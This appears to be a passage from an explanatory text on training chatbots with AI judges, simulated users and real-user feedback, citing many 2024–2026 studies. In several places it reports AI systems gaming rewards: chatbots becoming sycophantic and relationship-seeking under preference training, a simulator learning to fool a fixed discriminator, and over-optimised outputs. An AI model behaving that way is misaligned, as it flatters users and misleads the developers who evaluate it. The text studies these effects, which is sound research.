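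Training a model for people to use was harder. People preferred the starting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. Training on GPT-4's labels raised this to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%, so GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. The true gap may be smaller, because the same small pool of crowdworkers supplied the human labels and graded the results. A model trained on their labels could learn tastes that other people don't share. Dubois and colleagues note that these crowdworkers seemed to favour longer answers.

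Researchers still use AI judges in place of human raters. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from fewer preference labels. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the algorithm selects the pair whose comparison its reward model is most uncertain about. A simulator then chooses between the two. The simulator is a separate reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. It scores both answers and samples a winner using the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

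The method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match an ordinary pipeline that used 200,000. By extending the fitted curves well beyond the data, the researchers project a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million choices. They argue that the simulator is much larger than the models in training, so its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. This argument is a fair reason to expect faster learning from human labels too. But the same simulator graded the trained models, so the experiment couldn't reveal any difference between its preferences and people's. The simulator also gives each answer a single score, which leaves out the conflicts between groups that make human labels hard to pool.

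### Does a judge add evidence about values?

There is a general argument that AI labels can't make up for gaps in human data:

1. A judge is the product of a fixed body of past data.
2. Its verdict on a new answer depends only on that data, the material in front of it and perhaps some random noise.
3. So someone who already had the data would learn nothing more about people's values from the verdict.
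4. If the data contain no evidence about some value, then no number of verdicts will provide any.

The step from 2 to 3 follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't increase the information they carry about something else. The argument is valid, so the question is how much its premises rule out in practice.

AI judges are usually language models with wide pretraining, so they can learn about values that a judge trained only on preference labels would miss. In the college admissions example, most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, so their labels favour leaving it out. A pretrained judge has also learned from text in which students describe what the grant meant to them. It could recognise that the grant matters a great deal to a minority, provided that it is instructed to consider this rather than what most users prefer.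 The judge would still miss any value absent from all its training data, but this is a much weaker limitation, because people have written about most of the things they care about.

The argument also concerns what the data contain in principle, whereas a developer needs labels that a reward model can learn from. Suppose that each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. The majority of nine raters is then right about 90% of the time. A judge that has learned to predict the majority can be more accurate than any single rater, even if it learned only from their labels. GPT-4 was more consistent than people in Dubois and colleagues' test. A single judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4.

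However, the errors in pooled labels carry some information about how strongly people feel, and a judge that always gives the majority's choice removes it along with the noise.

Judges can help most by adding new material, which Premise 2 allows for. *Agent-as-a-Judge* focuses on judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. A judge that runs a program or looks up a drug dose obtains evidence that was not in anyone's labels. This evidence is about the answer, not about values, but it can help the judge apply the raters' values. Raters who value accuracy may approve a wrong dose because they don't know the right one, and a judge that checks the dose can serve that value better than they did.

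AI judges cannot use information that nobody has recorded, including much about the person who asked. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), paid participants questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics and chose between pairs of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B did little better than chance at predicting the choices. Reward models trained on the text of other comparisons from the study reached about 55% accuracy, and adding data on mouse movements and gaze raised this to 64%.

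The study had only 695 comparisons, and the test was hard because the answers came from good models whose errors were rarely obvious. Some of the choices may also have been arbitrary, and no method could predict those. But the rise to 64% shows that not all of them were, and that people's behaviour contained evidence about their preferences that was missing from the text.

### How far judges agree with people

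In an early and influential result, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites this as a reason to use AI judges at scale, but it also cites a test in which GPT-4's scores on a scale of 1 to 10 distinguished only three levels of quality. A judge can therefore be good at telling a strong answer from a weak one but useless for choosing between two strong ones. Preference training depends more on this finer distinction as models improve.

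Judges also make systematic errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite earlier findings that judges favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists, and that the order of the options affects their choices. Lee and colleagues found the effect of order especially strong in smaller judges, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that judges are sensitive to the wording of their prompts, and reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

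It can be hard to tell which error explains a result. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the simulated raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the older OpenAI model 79% of the time, while people did so 70% of the time. The gap could come from GPT-4 favouring its own writing, since it was among the models playing the raters. It could also arise if the simulated raters made fewer random errors than people, because they would then pick the better model more often.

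Newer judges still have these problems. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares frontier models with experts on business decisions, tried one frontier model as a judge and saw the biases described in earlier work on the first attempt. The paper treats human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended tasks, though it acknowledges that a different group of experts would have produced different numbers. It also notes that one judge is weak evidence about judges in general. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured how likely a judge was to choose each answer in a pair. On 43% of pairs, both answers had more than a 20% chance of being chosen, so a single recorded verdict can make a near toss-up look like a clear preference.

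Developers can reduce some biases by training a model specifically to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, say that such judges often outperform much larger general models and resist common biases better. They ask whether these judges stay reliable when newer models write the answers. This matters in a closed feedback loop because each policy update produces answers unlike those the judge learned from.

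### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Instead of listing a judge's biases one by one, a developer can measure their combined effect and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this, which works whatever the source of the predictions. Suppose that a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers people would approve. The judge rates a large number N of answers, and people rate a smaller random sample of n answers, which the judge rates too. The estimate is

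average judge verdict on the N answers + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the n answers

For example, a judge approves 60% of 100,000 answers. On 500 other answers, it approves 58% and people approve 50%. Its approval rate is therefore 8 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 52%. This correction is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the judge's verdicts don't depend on the human labels used to correct it. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A developer who tunes a judge on 500 human labels and then checks it against the same 500 will overestimate its accuracy.

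The untuned estimate can even be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. If AI verdicts are so plentiful that N is effectively unlimited, the best choice of λ reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision to a fraction

1 − ρ²

of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts.

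Suppose that people approve half the answers and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. People and the judge then approve the same 40% of answers, compared with 25% if their verdicts were unrelated. With approval scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Each set of verdicts has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. With the judge, the developer therefore needs 1 − 0.6² = 64% as many human labels for an equally precise estimate, or 640 instead of 1,000.

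The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 910 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 640 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 190 |

A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm, would save only 9% of the human labels.

### The limit when the model is as good as the judge

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better than this if verdicts are yes or no and the developer samples answers at random without modelling which prompts the judge finds hard. They also show that the squared correlation, ρ², is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the score of the model under test. In that case, even unlimited AI verdicts can't reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

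Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by approving every answer, but its verdicts would be worthless. If the judge instead rejects half the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, ρ² is about 0.20, and the developer still needs 80% of the human labels. The most useful judge with this accuracy rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Its ρ² is about 0.44, so the developer needs 56% of the labels.

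High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful, and it doesn't ensure a fair ranking of models. A judge that is right 85% of the time could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so only a measured gap of more than 30 points would show which model is better. The ranking can even be reversed. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. Each of those additional right answers contradicts the judge and counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score.

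In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, AI judges could not halve the number of human labels needed unless the judge was much better than the model being tested. Letting judges express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no reduced the number slightly further.

The limit applies only when the theorem's condition holds. It didn't hold in the balanced example above, where people approved only 50% of the answers and the judge was right 80% of the time. In that example, a judge with 90% agreement could save 64% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are also possible where judging an answer is much easier than writing one, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. They add that the limit applies equally to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. The theorem therefore isn't a reason to prefer just any human rater to an AI judge.

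### Why a good estimate can be a bad reward

Prediction-powered inference estimates the quality of a fixed model, but training changes the model and makes it give more of the answers that the judge overrates.

The correction can't prevent this because it is a single number, the judge's average error. Subtracting it from every answer's reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, and training depends only on those differences.

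Suppose a judge makes the mistake from the earlier example and overrates by 4 points the one answer in a thousand that cites a nonexistent study. Before training, its average error is only 0.004 points. After training with β = 0.2, 96% of the answers have this flaw, and the average error is about 3.8 points. If the developer collected human labels on the new answers, the corrected estimate would accurately show that the model had become much worse. But the developer would learn this only after training, and would still have to work out which answers the judge had overrated.

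In Constitutional AI, too much training against the reward model produced a chatbot that tended to answer harmful prompts harshly or with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A judge comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one with a kind remark, but ending every answer with one is hardly kind. Rewriting the principles, averaging over all 16 of them, and replacing the judge's near-certain verdicts with more moderate probabilities gave better results.

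AlpacaFarm shows how a developer could miss over-optimisation. When people supplied the labels and graded the results, more optimisation improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. When a single GPT-4 judge did both, the answers seemed to keep improving. Dubois and colleagues suspect that noise in the human labels contributed to the over-optimisation by making the reward model worse, and they reproduced the decline by adding noise to the simulated labels. The single judge's more consistent labels may therefore have reduced over-optimisation, while its grades may have hidden what remained. But people still preferred the model trained on human labels, and a developer relying only on GPT-4's grades would not have found this out.

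Adding some human labels to the training data may offset the judge's errors, but it needs care. Lee and colleagues trained on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. Human labels are probably most useful for outputs that the judge is likely to get wrong and that the policy is likely to move toward during training, as with the clinical notes chosen by envelope sampling.

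Dung and Mai wrote in 2025 that they knew of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the judge is substantially weaker than the model in training. They also observed that human and AI feedback share most of their failure modes, including a dependence on outputs being easier to judge than to produce. Computer programs are often easier to judge than to write, because the judge can run the code. With advice about someone's life, much of the difficulty is finding out what that person cares about, and a judge that reads the same conversation as the adviser has no more information about this.

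## Simulated users in place of real ones

An AI judge rates every answer by one standard, so its ratings don't show how well an answer would suit a particular person. A developer might learn this from a simulated user, a model that plays that person in conversation and may also rate the answers from that person's point of view. In the café example, a developer could prompt a model to act as a woman with savings and a business plan, have it ask the chatbot to review the plan, and then have it choose between two reviews.

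Researchers judge simulated users by three standards. The first is whether they sound like people. A simulated café owner should write messages like a real one's, including vague and hurried ones. The second is whether they predict people's judgements. The simulated owner should prefer the same review as the particular woman she is modelled on. The third is whether they produce assistants that real people prefer. A chatbot trained in conversation with simulated café owners should do better with real ones.

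A simulator that meets one standard may not meet the others. It could copy the way people type but fail to predict which review the woman would choose. It could also predict her choice every time and still give a chatbot poor practice, because it describes its problem so clearly that the chatbot never has to ask a question.

### People and their simulated twins

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on real people and on models simulating them. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots in 2023 and rated the answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which.

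The "original" chatbot was Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The "pooled" chatbot was the original trained further with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The "personal" chatbot was trained on the same ratings but also learned a short code for each rater, which it received with that person's messages. The "prompted" chatbot had no further training but received a written description of the person, based either on demographic facts alone or on those facts plus a summary of what the person had said and preferred in 2023.

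Each participant talked to all four chatbots about four subjects: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they sent one message and chose the best of the four replies. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before ranking the chatbots and rating each from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Chosen for best first reply | Odds of being ranked first, relative to the original | Average rating, relative to the original |
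|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 |

Preference training helped, but learning about each individual added little on average, even though pooling can lose a lot of value in theory. The personal chatbot was rated about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and their rankings did not differ reliably. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled chatbot may already adapt to people through the topics they raise and the way they write. The prompted chatbot did badly mostly because it wrote shorter answers. It also ran on small models with simple prompts, so its result is weak evidence about the personal settings in current commercial chatbots.

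To find out what preference training had changed, the researchers had an AI judge score the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two chatbots with preference training were more specific (by 0.46 points), more sycophantic (by 0.50) and more "relationship-seeking" (by 0.63), which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

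Multiplying the change in each trait by its association with ratings gives a rough breakdown of the gain, with about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings. But they suggest that much of the improvement was the kind people would want and a substantial part was not obviously good for them.

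#### How well the twins predicted people's rankings

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, description of their values and statement of how an AI should behave. One set of simulated users read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. Another set held their own conversations with the chatbots on the same four subjects, then ranked the chatbots.

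To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a person ranks four chatbots A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the simulated user ranks them B, A, D, C. There are six pairs. The rankings disagree about A and B and about C and D, and they agree about the other four pairs. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

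(4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. People are not perfectly consistent, so Kirk and colleagues also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that participant's own ratings.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user who read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
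| Simulated user who held new conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guess | 0 | 25% |

As a group, however, the simulated users appeared to match the real ones closely. Kirk and colleagues estimated each chatbot's overall popularity from the human rankings and from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for the simulated users who read real conversations and 0.98 for those who had conversations of their own.

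Both results can be true because a high correlation for the group doesn't require any knowledge of individuals, as a rough calculation shows. If rankings follow the Bradley–Terry model with the odds in the first table, people prefer the personal chatbot to the original 63% of the time and the pooled chatbot to the prompted one 67% of the time. Suppose each simulated user copied the ranking of a participant picked at random. The group result would match the human one almost perfectly, but the average tau between a simulated user and the person it was meant to simulate would be only about 0.06.

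If every simulated user gave the same ranking, with the personal chatbot first and the prompted one last, average tau would be about 0.22 and the favourite would be right 33% of the time. That tau is as high as the one for simulated users who read the conversations, so reaching it does not require telling individuals apart. Those simulated users did name favourites more accurately than the fixed ranking would, so they had picked up something about individuals. Simulated users who held their own conversations did no better than the fixed ranking on either measure. The simulated users could not have used the fixed ranking themselves, because they did not know which chatbot was which.

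The correlation of 0.99 was also calculated from only four chatbots, two of which were clearly more popular than the others. The simulated users who read real conversations ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, whereas humans ranked the personal one higher. A developer who relied on these simulated users would have learned that preference training helps but been wrong about whether personalisation adds anything.

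#### How the twins behaved

The order in which GPT-4o saw the chatbots strongly influenced its choices. Among simulated users who held their own conversations, the first chatbot came top 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Among real users, the chatbot in each position came top between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the group result, but it still made individual predictions worse.

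The simulated users also chose different topics from real people, often general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, immigration to the UK, or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users' conversations also varied less from one another than real people's did. This difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most.

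The AI judge rated simulated users' sycophancy towards the chatbot at 3.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.2 for real people, and the naturalness of their writing at 2.3, compared with 7.3. These differences changed how the chatbots responded. The chatbot tended to be slightly more sycophantic in its next reply when a real participant became more flattering, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer using these simulated users to study how flattery builds up in a conversation would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

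Kirk and colleagues tested the common but basic method of giving a general-purpose model a written profile. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. Better simulators may narrow these gaps. Other studies have tried giving simulators more information or training them on real conversations.

### Does more information about the person help?

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, asked six models to predict how individual students would rate AI-written feedback. The data came from 321 first-year high-school students in Japan who had answered biology questions and rated the feedback on their answers. They used a three-point scale for each of six criteria, such as how easy the feedback was to understand.

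Without examples of a student's earlier ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual individual ratings was around 0.1 for many of the models. Six examples from the same student raised it for every model, to a maximum of 0.479. This fits the argument that a judge can't add evidence about values that nobody has given it, because the examples were new evidence from the student. Some of the gain may also come from the models learning how generously each student rated. The researchers calculated the correlation across all students' ratings together, so a model would score better just by predicting higher ratings for students who rate everything highly.

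Personality profiles were less reliable. For average ratings of each type of feedback, adding personality traits raised one Gemini model's correlation with the students from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowered another's from 0.53 to 0.10. The models also tended to overestimate how useful the students would find feedback that covered everything needed for the answer, though a teacher might approve of such feedback too.

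By the formula for prediction-powered inference, a simulator with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the number of real ratings needed to estimate an average by about 1%. A correlation of 0.479 would reduce it by about 23%, but only after students had supplied the examples.

Simple decisions are easier to predict, such as the purchases in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, where each customer had one stated requirement and three options. Buying a home depends on many more things that a profile would leave out. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) used feedback from people and, separately, from AI to evaluate an AI system that writes personalised property listings. Developers need both kinds of feedback to find out whether simulated buyers are a fair substitute for real ones in a particular market.

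Another approach is to train the simulator to report how satisfied it is. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had simulated users write a private evaluation of each answer, including a rating from 1 to 5, before sending the next message. The largest model's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings in the main test. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred those reference ratings from conversation logs, so the test measured agreement with another model's estimate of how users felt. The logs contain little evidence of this, since by Gemini's count users criticised the assistant in 14% of their replies, praised it in about 1%, and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

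### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

For some purposes, a simulated user doesn't have to represent a particular individual. A company testing a customer-service agent mainly needs the simulated customers, taken together, to cause the same difficulties as real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and online orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and tasks for both. The people followed written instructions and had no real flight to change, so the study probably doesn't capture how angry or confused customers can get when their own money is involved.

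Even so, the simulators were easier to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, where a person might give only a first name and wait for a question. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, more than that with most general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest ones.

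Zhou and colleagues scored simulated customers' similarity to real people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines six measures. Four cover behaviour in the conversation, one how often the agent succeeds, and one the customer's ratings afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not consistently better at playing customers. Telling a model about the differences the researchers found made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

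The simulators' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed.

The study also compared people's views with τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Customers can't see the database, so some may have been wrong about what the agent did, and later audits have found errors in the benchmark. But an automatic check of the outcome doesn't measure how satisfied people are with it.

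*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary chatbot use. The researchers compared 24 simulators with the users in WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An AI model described how each user made requests, gave background information and reacted to answers, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions to measure how common each kind of behaviour was. On their scale, 0 means two groups behave identically. Two sets of real users differed by about 0.02 on writing tasks, while the best general-purpose simulator differed from real users by 0.47 on writing and 0.25 on coding. Combining simulators with different habits reduced the gap, which suggests developers should not rely on just one.

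How human a simulator seems also depends on the test, so a good score for realism in one setting is weak evidence of realism in another. HumanLM-opinion, a specialised simulator, was among the closest to real users on Mehri and colleagues' coding tasks but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the general-purpose models.

### Training assistants on simulated users

An unrealistic simulator could still be useful for training if the assistant learned skills that carried over to people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, and changing only the simulated user.

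One simulator was a general-purpose model told to act like a human user, which is the usual method. The other was the same model trained to predict what users in WildChat had written. Each simulated user had an aim, such as making a text more concise, which the assistant could learn only through the conversation. The simulated users only conversed with the assistant; after up to five exchanges, two AI judges who knew the aim scored the assistant's answers, and these scores were the reward for reinforcement learning.

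The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Each person took at least five turns and chose the better response at each one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained on the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
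| Trained on the fitted simulator, against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator produced no detectable benefit for real people. But a developer who tested the assistant only with that simulator would have seen the assistant's score rise from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. This resembles over-optimisation, except that the assistant had adapted to an unrealistic user instead of exploiting a mistaken reward.

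The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, at 88.5 and 88.7. But with the fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 72.9, while the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5. The latter also did best with another simulator, fitted to conversations from a later period.

Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing simulator by starting with a real user's first message and adding personality instructions such as "be impatient". On WildBench, a test built from real requests to chatbots and graded by AI judges, this raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55% to 61%. Training with the fitted simulator gave a win rate of 68%, and a larger fitted simulator raised this to 75%. Larger role-playing models brought no clear improvement. People did not test these additional assistants.

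The result from human participants is good evidence that training with realistic simulated users can help, but its scope is narrow. The participants did only writing tasks, and on WildBench the fitted simulator had no clear advantage over the role-playing one in mathematics or programming. The assistants were also far smaller than commercial ones. Because participants chose responses as they went along, the study measured which assistant they preferred at the time, not which one produced writing that achieved its purpose.

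### Newer simulators and what they were tested on

Simulators fitted to real conversations often stray from the goal they were assigned. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. As a result, an assistant can fail a test because the simulated user never mentioned an important requirement.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, built UserLM-2.0 to address this. They first trained a model on WildChat, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying every part of its aim, ending the conversation at the right time, and sounding human. To judge whether it sounded human, they trained a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator when the discriminator mistook its conversations for real ones.

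At first, the researchers kept the discriminator fixed. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, which is not how people write. Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations gave much better results, just as fresh labels can correct a reward model.

Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it was free of basic errors, covered at least 80% of the user's aim, ended properly and was classified as real by at least one of three discriminators. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 80.2% of real conversations and 14.1% of those from the best previously released simulator, the fitted one from Suh and colleagues' study. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% for aims with seven parts.

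Fooling one discriminator out of three is a fairly easy test to pass. A discriminator trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for real ones. Before reinforcement learning, the simulator scored 25% on the equivalent test. The extra training therefore made the conversations much more usable but also gave them patterns that a dedicated discriminator could recognise more easily.

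*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on real conversations and on people's reports of why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator was also rewarded for 13 kinds of awkward behaviour found in real users, such as changing the requirements partway through or judging the result by a standard they never mentioned. On RealUserSim, a benchmark of similarity to human conversations, the simulator scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best general-purpose model.

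The researchers then trained AI agents with MIMESIS and tested them with nine other simulators. These agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with all nine simulators. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. This result is encouraging because, in Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that did better with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred. But the evidence for that link comes from one study of small assistants, and the nine simulators may share mistakes that people would expose.

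The human evidence behind these results varies a great deal:

| Study | Source of human evidence | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 people ranking chatbots | Simulated rankings and conversations |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | 321 students rating feedback | Predicted ratings |
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 people playing customers | Simulated behaviour and ratings, and the agent's success rate |
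| Suh and colleagues | 283 people writing with assistants | Assistants trained on simulated users |
| Gul and colleagues (UserLM-2.0) | Logs of real conversations | Simulated conversations |
| Phan and colleagues (MIMESIS) | Benchmarks built from human data | Simulated behaviour; the trained agents met only other simulators |

Of these six, only Suh and colleagues' study shows that training an assistant on simulated users can make real people prefer it.

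### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated users can help a developer rank systems when the differences are large. Kirk and colleagues' twins correctly separated the chatbots with preference training from those without it, and a developer could run such a comparison on hundreds of candidates. Developers need real people to compare systems that perform similarly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same. People also need to check the agents' success rates, because simulators can rank systems correctly while making all of them look better than they are.

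It is also reasonable to use simulators for practice conversations, at least for writing, if they have learned from real users. Developers should test the trained assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training, since a high score with the one that was may mean very little. They also need to keep checking the simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that it has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and logs of conversations with older models don't show how people respond to the new one.

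Tests with simulated users can reveal an agent's faults. If an agent books the wrong flight for a polite simulated customer who provides every detail, it will probably do the same for a difficult real one. Success is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform in deployment, because real customers may be less clear. Someone still has to read the failed conversations, since the simulated customer may have caused the failure by leaving out a requirement or contradicting itself.

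None of this supports using a simulated user in place of a specific person. A profile of someone is a poor substitute for asking them whether they would prefer a blunt review to a gentle one. The student ratings suggest that examples of the person's own judgements help, but a developer would still have to ask the person for those examples.

Simulated users are also weak on new topics. GPT-4o could not raise events missing from its training data, and old logs do not contain people's reactions to those events. Kirk and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from current news. This would make the topics more realistic, but the simulator would still have to predict how people feel about them, and a developer could check those predictions only by asking people.

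Effects that develop slowly are even harder to measure with simulated users. PRISM-X participants spent less than an hour on average with their chatbots, and they rewarded traits that could encourage dependence over months of use. The experiments that compared simulated users with people measured ratings and choices made during or soon after a conversation. They therefore provide no evidence that a simulated user would answer reliably if a developer told it that six months had passed and asked whether it regretted relying on the chatbot.

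## Learning from real users after release

Once a model is in use, developers can ask users directly what they think of its answers. A simulation of a café owner can predict which chatbot review of her business plan she would prefer, but the real owner also sends the plan to a bank. If the bank rejects it because the room can't seat enough customers, she learns something about the review that wasn't available to a rater or a simulator. Real users have their own tasks and standards, and the results affect them.

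Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on answers to their own questions. But while a company can monitor the raters it pays, nobody controls the quality of users' labels, and a user who clicks at random has no reason to stop.

### From signals to training data

| Kind of signal | Examples | How a developer can train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit judgement | A thumbs-up, a heart, a choice between two answers | Fit a reward model to the judgements, or train the policy on them directly |
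| Behaviour | Rephrasing a request, correcting an answer, continuing, leaving | Predict the behaviour and reward answers that encourage it, or rewrite the answer to meet the complaint |
| Task result | Code that stays in a project, a request that an agent resolves | Use the result as the reward |

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user's choice is an ordinary preference label, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another.

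Developers get much more data from users' behaviour than from their explicit judgements, but behaviour is harder to interpret. A user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, and one who continues may be enjoying the conversation or still trying to get a usable answer. Task results are often a closer measure of what the user wanted, but they are available only where a developer can observe success.

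### Training on good and bad labels alone

*KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which lets a developer train on judgements of single answers without turning them into comparisons. Each example has a prompt, one answer and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

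Let r be the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. In the version that *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the value of an example is

desirable: λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

undesirable: λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL distance from the starting model, and λ_D and λ_U are weights that the developer chooses. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average value.

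With β = 1, z₀ = 0 and both weights equal to 1, an answer whose probability hasn't changed has a value of 0.5, whatever its label. Doubling its probability raises the value to 0.67 if the answer is desirable and lowers it to 0.33 if it is undesirable. The curve flattens at both ends, so at r = 5 or r = −5 an example affects the policy less than 3% as strongly as it did at r = 0. A label that contradicts what the policy has already learned from many others therefore has little effect. This reduces the damage from careless clicks, but also the influence of users who sincerely hold a minority view.

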